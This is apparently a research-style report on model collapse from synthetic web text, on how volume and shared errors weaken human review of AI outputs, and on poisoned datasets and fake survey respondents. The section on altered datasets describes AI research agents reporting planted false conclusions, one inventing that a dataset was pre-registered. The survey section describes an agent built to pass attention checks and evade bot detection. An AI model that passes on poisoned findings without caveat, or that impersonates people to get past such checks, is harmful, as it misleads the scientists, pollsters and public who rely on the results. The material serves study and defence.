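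The assumption that data accumulate is partly realistic. Training sets have grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for Llama 3, and Common Crawl keeps its old archives. But developers don't have to train on everything they have. If a developer keeps its training set at a fixed size while the web fills with synthetic text, the share of human-written text in the set will shrink unless the developer deliberately preserves it.

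Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a gloomier conclusion. They also studied linear regression, but with a single training set in which a fixed share p of the data is synthetic. When there is plenty of data, the error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²,

where n is now the number of data points and c² measures how far the synthetic data departs from the real relationship. More data reduces the ordinary error, σ²d/n, but not p²c². They therefore write that as little as 1 per cent synthetic data can cause model collapse.

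"Collapse" here means that the model eventually stops improving as the data grows, which is much milder than the gibberish the word suggests. If σ² and c² are both 1, a 1 per cent share of synthetic data leaves a minimum error of 0.0001, and the ordinary error is larger than this until there are 10,000 data points per feature. At a 24 per cent share, the minimum is 0.058, and the ordinary error falls below it at about 17 data points per feature. On this theory, increasing the share of synthetic data from small to large matters far more than adding a little to a dataset that had none.

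The two theories are compatible because they make different assumptions about the synthetic data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume it comes from models fitted to data, so larger batches make it more accurate, while Dohmatob and colleagues assume it has an error that never shrinks. In practice, synthetic text probably has both kinds of error. A model may be wrong about a village because its training data included too little about the place, which more data would fix, or because its developers trained it to sound confident, which more data from the same model would not fix.

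Dohmatob and colleagues also tested small GPT-2-type language models. Adding good synthetic stories to real ones slowed the models' improvement. The researchers expected improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment did not run long enough to show whether it would.

The largest experiment in this dispute, reported in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, gave mixed results. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They had an existing model either rewrite web pages or write new textbook chapters from keywords, then combined this synthetic text with ordinary web text in different proportions.

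At the larger data sizes, models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rewritten pages alone were no better than web text. Textbooks alone were clearly worse on many kinds of text, especially when the training set was small. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two-thirds textbooks never did. Kang and colleagues concluded that the rewritten pages showed no sign of collapse and that the textbooks followed the pattern that collapse theory predicts.

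The most likely reason is that a rewritten page keeps most of the human author's knowledge, whereas a chapter generated from keywords contains only what the model learned in training. Kang and colleagues compared rewritten pages with unfiltered web text. Because rewriting also cleans up a page, the gain may be smaller for developers who already filter their data. They also trained their models on only one generation of synthetic text, so the experiment can't show whether errors build up over many generations.

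### Synthetic text that developers choose

Developers also produce synthetic text for their own training sets. Kang and colleagues cite Microsoft's Phi models, which learned largely from textbook-style material, and Meta's use of synthetic reasoning examples in a separate stage of training. Phi's developers argued that synthetic text particularly helps with reasoning, but acknowledged that it could weaken a model's factual knowledge.

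This practice doesn't contradict the theory of collapse, because the developer can check the text before using it. If a model writes ten programs and the developer keeps the two that pass a set of tests, the tests add information that the model didn't have. Similarly, someone who knew the bell curve's original variance could restore it by discarding some of the numbers near the middle in each round. But a filter that scores smooth, typical prose highly would discard the unusual pages first and so speed up the narrowing.

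A business owner who publishes a chatbot-written page may have read it through, but has little reason to check that it adds anything new. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. Developers who use the web also train on human-written text, which still makes up most of the crawlable web by every estimate above.

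Models kept improving through 2026, while the synthetic share of Common Crawl roughly doubled since the start of 2025. This is strong evidence against a general decline in models at the present share. It is weaker evidence that synthetic text does no harm, because developers were also using more computing power and better methods, so models could have improved more slowly than they would have on a cleaner web. Dolezal and colleagues expect the later stages of training to escape most of the effect, since developers largely create the data for those stages themselves. Much of the recent progress could have come from those stages.

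### What disappears first

Models can improve on average while losing rare facts. Suppose that one document in 100,000 mentions a certain fact, and that a model reproduces this frequency perfectly. If the next training set consists of 100,000 documents from that model, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions the fact. If none does, later models can't recover it, because it is no longer in the training data. A fact mentioned in ten documents per 100,000 would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of vanishing in one round. Keeping the original documents prevents the fact from disappearing entirely, but as synthetic text accumulates, mentions of it make up a smaller share of each model's training data.

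Experiments have shown this kind of loss. In the face images that Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied, broad features such as gender survived when old data accumulated, but glasses and accessories disappeared. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that language models can stay fluent while their facts deteriorate, so a reader might not notice the damage.

Minority languages are at risk because they have so few human-written pages that a modest amount of synthetic text can make up a large share. According to He and Govindan, earlier research found that much of the web in such languages is machine translation. Visokay and colleagues estimate that only 17 per cent of pages without English contain AI text, about half the share for English-only pages, but their evidence was limited. Their detector caught just 36 per cent of the non-English AI text in a test set, and more than half of the non-English pages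 were in languages on which they could not test it. Their figures also do not separate large languages from small ones.

The evidence on style is less clear. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) cites experiments in which repeated training on synthetic text reduced the variety of words, sentence structures and meanings. On the web, Dolezal and colleagues found no significant loss of stylistic variety, though 83 per cent of the Americans they surveyed thought individual styles were disappearing. Their measure compares the three-character sequences that pages share, which is a crude guide to style. Bestvater and colleagues instead counted particular habits in dated pages published since ChatGPT's release. Em dashes were about twice as frequent in early 2026 as in early 2023, and the "it's not just X, it's Y" construction was nearly three times as frequent.

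None of these studies measured a loss in a deployed model. The experiments used small models that the researchers trained themselves, and the web surveys measured pages. Kang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that large-scale evidence of collapse from practical training was still limited.

Developers can still train on pages archived before 2022, which offers some protection, but those pages don't cover later events or discoveries. If a model wrote most of the few pages about a small-town election in 2025 or a newly described beetle, there is no older human account to check them against.

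## How volume weakens human review of AI outputs

Machine-made text also reaches people who have to check it before anyone relies on it, such as programmers who review an AI agent's code and software maintainers who read bug reports that strangers produced with a chatbot. A reviewer has to look at a faulty item, recognise that it is faulty, and act before it does harm. Extra volume makes all of this harder, because the reviewer sees a smaller share of the items, has less time for each, and may reach the right decision too late.

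### A hundred checks a day

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs a day, ten of them with serious faults, and reviewers have time to check 100 chosen at random. Even if they recognise every fault they see, they find one a day on average, and on about 35 per cent of days they find none. If the system produces 10,000 outputs a day and ten are still faulty, they find one every ten days on average. The table also covers the case where faults increase along with output.

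| Per day, with 100 random checks | 1,000 outputs, 10 faults | 10,000 outputs, 10 faults | 10,000 outputs, 100 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs checked | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Faults found | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Faults that get through | 9 | 9.9 | 99 |

The last case may be the easiest to overlook. Eleven times as many faults get through, but reviewers find faults as often as before, so the review seems to work as well as ever.

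Volume also makes alarms less reliable. Suppose an automatic alarm catches 90 per cent of faults and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound outputs. By the same formula as for decoys, about 15 per cent of its flags are correct when 10 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, but fewer than 2 per cent are correct when 10 of 10,000 are faulty. People respond less to alarms that are usually false, a problem known in hospitals as alarm fatigue.

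Delays begin before reviewers reach their limit, because items arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. In the simplest model from queueing theory, where arrivals and handling times are random, the average time from an item's arrival to a decision is 1/(c − a) days. Here c is the average number of items reviewers can handle in a day, and a is the average number that arrive. If reviewers can handle ten, a decision takes an average of a fifth of a day when five arrive, one day when nine arrive and ten days when 9.9 arrive. If eleven arrive, the backlog grows by an average of one item a day for as long as the flood lasts.

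*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74 per cent of which relied mainly on human evaluation. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's cases and 29.6 per cent of the other's. At 10,000 outputs a day, that is a difference of 960 reviews a day, so a system's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how many reviewers it needs.

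### Why people miss rare faults

Reviewers miss some of the faults they look at, and they miss a larger share when faults are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 by asking people to search displays for a target. People missed 7 per cent of targets when half the displays contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of displays did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

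Experts show the same pattern in their own work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 specialist radiologists over nine months, so that only about 1 per cent of cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12 per cent. They knew the later session was an experiment, so prevalence wasn't the only difference, but one would expect them to take more care over what seemed to be real patients.

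The rarity of targets seems to affect how much evidence people need before reporting one more than how well they can detect them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not measurably change. A reviewer might therefore query a doubtful line of code in a batch full of mistakes but pass the same line in a mostly sound batch.

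The effect was stronger when experimenters told people after each trial whether they had been right. Reviewers of AI outputs seldom get such quick feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the problem for them. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which may mean that weaker results went unpublished.

Boredom may also matter. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. A quarter of the displays were followed by a question about whether they had been thinking about something else. Mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect in most of the analyses. This doesn't fit easily with the pooled results, since a distracted person should also get worse at telling targets from non-targets. But if the finding holds up, shorter shifts might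 help more than reminders to be suspicious.

People are especially likely to miss rare kinds of fault. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a game with 78 kinds of illegal item spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. If the reviewers with 100 checks a day did as well at similar rates, they would find 0.92 faults a day among 1,000 outputs and 0.027 among 10,000, or one every 37 days. The tenfold rise in volume would reduce their finds about 34-fold. This is only a rough guide, because scanning a picture for an object is very different from working out whether a program or an argument is sound.

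### Reviewing a coding agent's work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) directly tested human review of AI-written code. Each of 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, failed the supplied tests on two, and had a silent defect that those tests missed on the other two. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

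Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a result. In 79 per cent of the cases where they failed to fix one, they still rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Rarity can't explain these misses, because two-thirds of the agent's solutions were defective. The participants seem to have relied too heavily on the tests the code had passed. Dissanayake and colleagues cite decades of research in which people monitored reliable machines less closely and deferred to their recommendations. Some of the 12 other AI users they interviewed described checking less after a run of good results. A reviewer who handles a large volume of mostly sound output would see many such runs.

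Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the defect, so spending longer might not have helped those who failed to resolve it. But at 10.8 minutes each, 100 checks would take 18 hours, and a reviewer with one working day to finish them will do many as quickly as the participants who didn't resolve the defect.

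A visible failure made participants more alert, but apparently not for long. They caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with failed tests, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. If alertness does fade this fast, extra correct output would do harm simply by spacing the failures further apart.

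### Bug reports and code from strangers

Programmers use "slop" for low-quality AI material that looks competent and takes far less work to produce than to check. The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over networks, have had to cope with a great many slop reports and, later, a great many good ones.

In September 2025, seven maintainers of the software project curl were assessing three or four security reports a week. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), by the project's leader, describes assessments that took anything from hours to several days and usually involved several people. At the time, curl ran a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people who report genuine security flaws. Worthless AI-written reports became so common that the project closed the bounty on 1 February 2026.

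By April the slop had gone, but *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that submissions were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, nearly all of them written with some help from AI. Between 15 and 16 per cent described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI tools became common. In one week in October the team received about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. That is roughly twenty times the rate of a year earlier. Even if each report took one person only two hours, ten reports would take 20 hours of work a day, not counting fixes.

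When a higher share of reports are genuine, reviewers can more easily stay alert and judge well, but they have just as much to read and can't ignore the flood. In reply to people who recommend ignoring it, *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) points out that the reports are typically correct, though much too wordy, and that curl's users would be exposed if nobody acted on them.

Stenberg doesn't call these reports slop, but *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) argues that their length is itself slop, since it adds to the reviewer's work without helping anyone assess the finding. The maintainers of QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, have the same complaint. Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, describes a report of nearly 4,000 words with a persuasive account of a fault. A reader could eventually work out that corrupted data may stop the program,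 but would still need a specialist to say whether that was serious.

The curl reports came from people who wanted a reward or had found a real problem, so the flood was a side effect. In a QEMU case that looks more like deliberate flooding, one account filed 120 plausible issues within a few minutes. Bennée calls such reports spam but gives no motive.

Maintainers also receive more proposed changes to their code, known as pull requests. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analysed 1,154 posts by developers on Reddit and Hacker News. One developer's team had six reviewers for 30 pull requests a day. At an hour each, these would take five hours of every reviewer's day. Other developers complained that they were the first person to read the code they were reviewing. Baltes and colleagues collected only discussions that used the phrase "AI slop", so the posts show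 what annoyed developers but not how common the problem was.

They also stress that slop can come from people who mean to help. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, suspects a more selfish motive, which is to impress recruiters who look at programmers' public contributions. An AI agent can now choose a project, find a fault in it and propose a fix on behalf of somebody who has never used the software.

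Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, looked at pull requests that maintainers had flagged as slop. The number of these pull requests rose from mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Maintainers accepted few of them, typically closed them within three days, and mostly gave no reason. The reasons they did give ranged from code that wouldn't build to a feeling that the code looked like AI. Quick decisions save a lot of time, but maintainers who go by a feeling will sometimes reject a sound change.

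The strain extends beyond these projects. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey in which maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Donald Knuth temporarily stopped accepting corrections to his books in November 2026 because readers using language models could produce them faster than he could check them.

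Someone who wanted to delay a project's fix for a particular flaw could create the same queue on purpose, even with reports that were all wrong. The maintainers of these projects mostly attribute the reports they receive to bounties, CV-building and careless use of AI, so their experience isn't evidence of a deliberate flood, but it suggests how effective one could be.

### Letting an AI read first

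One remedy is to have an AI system screen the outputs and pass only the suspicious ones to a person. In the example with ten faults in 10,000 outputs, suppose the system catches nine of the faults and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the sound outputs. It flags about 109 outputs, and reviewers who check 100 of them will find about eight faults a day, compared with one every ten days from random checks. But if the system wrongly flags 10 per cent of the sound outputs, it flags about 1,000 in total, and reviewers who check 100 of those will find fewer than one fault a day.

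Tests of AI reviewers don't always measure false alarms. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI systems on 100 errors planted in scientific papers. Seven of the errors were missed by every system, and all the systems did poorly when the error was an omission. Another group, at the University of Chicago, used the same method with its own planted errors, and its best system found 71.6 per cent of them. The 100-error test did not check how many of the systems' other complaints were mistaken, so a journal couldn't use it to work out how much time such a system would save its human reviewers.

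Errors that every system misses are a bigger problem if people look only at flagged items. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. When people reviewed only flagged cases, 21 jurisdictions reached their target if the AI caught every error the researchers assumed it could find, and 17 did if it caught 60 per cent of them. When people also carried out ordinary reviews, 27 and 25 jurisdictions did, so the results depended less on the AI. The simulation assumed that 80 per cent of flags marked real errors, which is unlikely where only one output in 1,000 is faulty.

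Random checks of unflagged outputs are worth keeping, mainly to estimate how much the AI misses. If reviewers in the example set aside 20 checks a day for the roughly 9,900 unflagged outputs, and one of those outputs was faulty each day, they would find a fault about once every 500 days.

Reviewers could also judge a large batch by a sample, as QEMU's maintainers might have done with the 120 issues. Suppose 15 per cent of the issues were genuine, about the share of curl's reports that turned out to be vulnerabilities. A maintainer who checked five at random would find no genuine issues 44 per cent of the time, and would then reject the whole batch, including 18 genuine issues.

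### Planting known faults

Managers can counter the low-prevalence effect by planting known faults and telling reviewers whether they caught them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that this reduced misses in a letter-search task. The benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones, so it may not carry over to new kinds of fault. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, earlier researchers tried seven remedies, and only brief periods of frequent targets with feedback helped, though they also increased false alarms.

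*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) reports a field experiment in which people on a medical platform looked for blasts, a type of immature blood cell. Blasts appeared in 20 per cent of the unlabelled images. People missed fewer of them when about half of the feedback images showed one, and when they could give a probability instead of a yes or no.

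Each planted fault also takes up a check that could have gone to a real item. The radiologists in the mammography study caught 70 per cent of cancers when they were rare and 88 per cent when they were common. Even if planting faults improved detection by that much, reviewers would find more real faults only if planted items took up less than about a fifth of their checks. Planting enough to raise prevalence to 50 per cent, as in the radiologists' later session, would leave so few checks for real items that reviewers would find fewer real faults than before.

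### Keeping people out

Other remedies reduce the number of incoming items, but each turns away people with something useful to report. A ban on AI-written reports would have hurt curl. According to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, AI-powered tools had discovered all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication.

Such a ban is also hard to enforce. LWN, a news site about free software, reports that curl added a question about AI use to its submission form, but senders answered it honestly only for the first few reports. Vanderose found that only 14 per cent of the flagged pull requests came with a disclosure. Stenberg tried banning people who sent AI-written reports, but they could open a new account the next day. Identity checks would make that harder but also shut out people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an employee who finds a flaw in software that their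 employer would rather not discuss.

Reviewers could charge a deposit and return it for valid reports. If a valid report earns $500 and a careless sender has a 5 per cent chance of being right, each report brings in $25 on average, so the deposit would have to exceed about $26 to make sending it unprofitable. An honest beginner with the same chance of being right would face the same loss, and $26 matters much more to a student in a poor country than to a security company.

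Abolishing the reward removes the incentive to submit slop without charging anyone, but it shuts out researchers who live on bounties. Slop stopped reaching curl within weeks of the bounty's closure, but AI tools were improving quickly at the same time, so it isn't clear how much the closure contributed. Garland (2026) reports in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* that Google has also frozen its bounty for open-source software.

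Limits on each contributor take less work to run. In October 2026, curl cut the number of open pull requests allowed per person to two, whether or not they use AI. Under a similar limit, whoever filed QEMU's 120 issues would have needed 60 accounts. The limit also slows the most productive honest contributors. Some developers in the study by Baltes and colleagues refuse to review any change of more than 500 lines, which is hard on someone whose change can't sensibly be divided.

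Curl's maintainers have also tried to find more reviewers. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the project would handle reports of low and medium severity in public so that anyone could help assess them. More than 90 per cent of submissions over the previous few years had been below high severity. Stenberg accepts that this change doesn't reduce the work per report and that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit each flaw, which puts curl's users at slightly more risk.

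By mid-November, people had submitted more than 50 reports in public. The project had also asked Anthropic to scan its code, and received 45 findings at once. According to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*, the team had by then confirmed five of these as vulnerabilities and considered almost all the others ordinary bugs, so nearly all the findings were worth reviewing.

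## How false reference material misleads those who check AI outputs

A reviewer with plenty of time can still approve a false answer if the source they check it against contains the same error. Checking a source helps only if it tends to be wrong about different things from the AI system, which is not the case when the system took its answer from the page the reviewer opens. Overloaded reviewers miss errors because they have too much to read, but a single false page can mislead a reviewer who has time to check.

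### When the answer and the source share an error

One Poison Fountain passage that Zhang and colleagues collected advises programmers on `datetime.UTC`, a Python name for the universal time zone, and adds the note "Python 3.20+". The name has existed since version 3.11, and there is no version 3.20.

Suppose a programming blog repeats the false claim that `datetime.UTC` needs Python 3.20. An AI assistant searches the web, finds the blog and tells a programmer to avoid the name. A colleague reviewing the code looks up the claim, finds the same blog and approves the change. A link from the assistant would save the colleague time but wouldn't expose the error, because the colleague could use it only to confirm that the assistant reported the page correctly. This mistake would do little harm, since Python has another name for the same thing, but a wrong drug dose could be approved in the same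 way.

Suppose that 100 of an assistant's 1,000 answers are wrong, and that a reviewer approves only answers that match a reference source, as 95 per cent of the right ones do. If the source's errors are unrelated to the assistant's, 2 per cent of the wrong answers might match, so the reviewer would approve two of them. If a fifth of the wrong answers came from the pages the reviewer consults, and 95 per cent of those matched, the reviewer would approve about 21 wrong answers in total. If all the wrong answers came from those pages, the reviewer would approve 95 of them along with 855 right answers, so one approved answer in ten would be wrong, the same proportion as before the check.

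A second source helps a reviewer only if its author didn't copy the first. Poison Fountain is a poor way to create false agreement between sources, because each defect that human checkers confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 responses collected. A reviewer is much more likely to find a matching false page when a campaign repeats one claim on many sites, as the Pravda network does, or when the false pages are about a private person whom few others have written about.

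### Altered datasets for AI research agents

Scientists now use AI agents that search for data, analyse it and write up the results. *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) tested what happens when somebody downloads a public dataset, changes it to support a false conclusion and uploads the altered copy. The paper calls this "indirect data poisoning", although the false data doesn't have to enter any model's training set. It compares the method with the tobacco industry's campaign to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. That campaign needed money, ghostwriters and cooperative academics, whereas with poisoned datasets honest scientists would publish the false findings without knowing it.

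The researchers chose five subjects: discrimination in hiring, immigration and fertility in Europe, police traffic stops in Philadelphia, the safety of self-driving cars, and the effect of generative AI on people's motivation. For each subject, they made two altered datasets that supported opposite conclusions. The genuine Philadelphia data ended in mid-2018, so the researchers invented stops up to the end of 2024. In one version the rate at which police stopped Black drivers rose steadily, and in the other it fell. For self-driving cars, they made up mileage figures and fatal accidents. Every altered dataset came with a misleading description, and the description on motivation criticised the methods behind the genuine data.

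To keep the false data off the public web, the researchers stored it in private repositories on four data-sharing platforms. The agents searched these platforms through a program that used the researchers' access key, so the private datasets appeared among the public ones. The program also changed the label that would have identified the false datasets as private. There was no sign in the agents' logs that they had noticed.

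One researcher altered the data while another wrote the research questions, none of which mentioned a dataset. Three agents worked on the questions in 450 runs and downloaded the altered data in 84 per cent of them. They reported false results without caveat in 49.6 per cent of runs, and used the false data but expressed some doubt in another 9.8 per cent. Two opposite conclusions were about equally easy to plant.

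The agents flagged a problem with the data in only 27 runs, and in 23 of those they attributed it to honest error. Some made the false data seem more credible than its description did. One agent wrote that the dataset was pre-registered, meaning its creators had published their plan before collecting the data. Others had both the false and genuine versions and criticised the genuine one. Finding a reliable source didn't always correct the error, because the false description had already given the agent reasons to distrust that source.

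Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 reported false results without a caveat in 55 per cent of runs, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro in 62 per cent, and Codex with GPT-5.5 in 31 per cent. All three companies have since released newer models, which may do this less often.

The download rate may be higher than it would be on the open web, because the researchers told the agents to try their search program first. In a few runs without that instruction, the agents still looked for datasets, but this doesn't show that they would have found the altered ones. The evidence is stronger on what happened after a download. About 59 per cent of the runs in which an agent downloaded the altered data ended with false results and no caveat.

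### Which warnings helped

Longer questions that asked for a critical analysis reduced the share of runs with a false conclusion from 61 to 27 per cent. This was partly because the agents downloaded the altered data less often; they were no better at recognising it.

Gyevnár and colleagues then tried two other sets of instructions in 450 more runs. One told the agent to behave as an honest, rigorous and critical scientist. The other added a five-part audit of each dataset: look for credible papers that use it, check its downloads and other signs of popularity, look for statistical oddities, compare it with related datasets, and consider whether somebody had manipulated it.

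| Instructions | Runs that used false results, with or without caveats | Runs that flagged the data |
|---|---|---|
| Short research question | 77% | 8% |
| With the scientist persona | 55% | 31% |
| With the persona and the audit | 9% | 77% |

With the persona alone, 16.7 per cent of runs still reported false results without a caveat, but none did with the audit. The audit also rejected three genuine datasets, which the researchers count as a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent.

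Statistical oddities and disagreement with related datasets were the best predictors of an agent rating a dataset as high-risk. The explicit warning about manipulation mattered less, though it may have made the agents more likely to suspect it. The researchers did not test the five parts separately, and the same agents produced both the partial scores and the final rating, so it isn't clear which parts a scientist could leave out.

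Comparing a dataset with related ones also works only if some of the related ones are genuine. The researchers made only one altered version of each dataset available at a time, but an attacker could upload several that agreed with one another. The attacker could also make them look popular, because three of the four platforms count downloads by a dataset's own owner.

### AI answers in surveys

Surveys and paid ratings are reference material too, because researchers use them to find out what people think. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they estimated that the workers had used language models for 33 to 46 per cent of the summaries, but the sample contained only 46 summaries.

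*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) reports a later, larger study on Prolific, a similar platform aimed at researchers. It estimated that about a third of 168 workers used a model. In a second experiment, asking people directly not to use one and showing the abstract as an image reduced the estimate from 27.6 to 15.9 per cent. Summaries that seemed model-written kept 40 per cent of the abstract's key terms, against 31 per cent for the others. A researcher who screened summaries for quality would therefore have favoured the machine-made ones.

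Those workers had to copy text to and from a chatbot. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that could complete a whole survey. It gave each simulated person an age, education, income and home state, remembered earlier answers, and typed with occasional mistakes. Researchers often include attention checks, questions that anyone reading carefully should get right. The agent passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 trials of these checks. It also declined 97.7 per cent of tasks that are easy for a model but hard for most people, such as writing Fortran code.

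Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate led. So few would be enough because the race was close. In a poll of 1,600, a two-point lead is 32 people, so 33 extra supporters of the other candidate would reverse it. Human impostors could do the same, though recruiting them would take more work.

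Passing the checks in one survey is easier than getting into many surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that platforms such as Prolific also track a respondent's devices, identity and behaviour over time, and that Westwood didn't test an agent against those defences. The objection is sound, although one of the five critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

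Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured how often AI agents appeared to be answering surveys on seven platforms. They first tried 12 tests on 211 people in person and kept the five that people rarely failed but agents often did. The most effective tests analysed typing, for example by checking for an unnaturally even rhythm. Only 2.4 per cent of the people tested in person failed any of the five, compared with 6 per cent of respondents on Prolific and 41 per cent on Mechanical Turk. Some of the online respondents who failed may have been people who pasted in text, and the tests can miss people who get help from a chatbot.

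The tests caught an agent with an expanded version of Westwood's instructions every time it worked alone, so Westwood was too pessimistic about detection. However, one agent built by someone who knew the tests was never caught. It took nearly three times as long as a person and cost $6.23 to run, for a survey that paid $1. That loss would deter somebody who wanted the money but not somebody who wanted to change a poll. Running 52 fake respondents would cost about $324, plus the cost of getting them into the sample.

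The cost of using AI agents to answer surveys may also fall. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran three freely available models on their own computer, so each survey cost only the electricity. All nine agents they tested failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught them all. On average, the agents differed most from people in their written answers. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that detectors of machine-written text did little better than chance when an agent imitated a complete respondent. The two findings are compatible because a clear difference between averages may not be enough to classify one person's answer.

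### Ratings that train and test models

AI developers also depend on human judgements. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's possible answers, and developers use the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. They then train the first model to produce answers that score highly. If the people ranking answers ask a chatbot which is better, the reward model learns to reproduce the chatbot's judgements, including its mistakes. If developers later test the finished model using ratings produced in the same way, those mistakes may receive good ratings.

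Hiring more raters doesn't necessarily help. Suppose three people compare two answers, and each independently picks the better one 80 per cent of the time. Their majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. If two of them secretly use the same chatbot, which is also right 80 per cent of the time, their shared choice always decides the majority, so the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time. The ratings would also look more reliable, because the two chatbot users always agree, while two independent raters agree only 68 per cent of the time.

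Changing whose ratings count can have a large effect. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the least consistent raters from existing data and found that the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Their study was about raters with no settled opinion, not raters who use AI. We can't tell from the surveys and summarising tasks how many of the ratings that AI companies buy come from models, because those companies may screen and supervise their raters more closely.

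### AI judges of deliberately wrong text

Developers could use AI reviewers openly instead. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the definitions that their three human checkers had used on 322 Poison Fountain samples, and compared the results. They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

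A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kimi-K2, for example, agreed with the human verdict on 80 per cent of samples. It flagged 59.6 per cent of all samples as defective, while the human reviewers flagged 68.0 per cent. Two reviewers flagging samples at random at those rates would agree 53.5 per cent of the time (0.596 × 0.680 + 0.404 × 0.320 = 0.535). Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.535) / (1 − 0.535), or 0.57.

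| Model | Samples flagged | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 59.6% | 80% | 0.57 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 63.0% | 80% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.6% | 77% | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69.3% | 74% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 73% | 0.31 |
| GLM-4-32B | 38.2% | 55% | 0.16 |

The three people reached a kappa of 0.92 with one another. This isn't strictly comparable with the models' figures, because it uses a version of kappa for groups while theirs compare each model with the human majority, but the gap is large. Flagging every sample would have matched the people 68 per cent of the time, more often than GLM-4-32B did, but would have had a kappa of zero.

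DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged almost the same share of samples as the people did, so a developer who looked only at that share would think it was an excellent judge, but it often flagged different samples. The models did better with invented facts and non-existent functions, which readers can often spot in a single line, than with broken logic and misused functions, which usually require them to read the whole sample.

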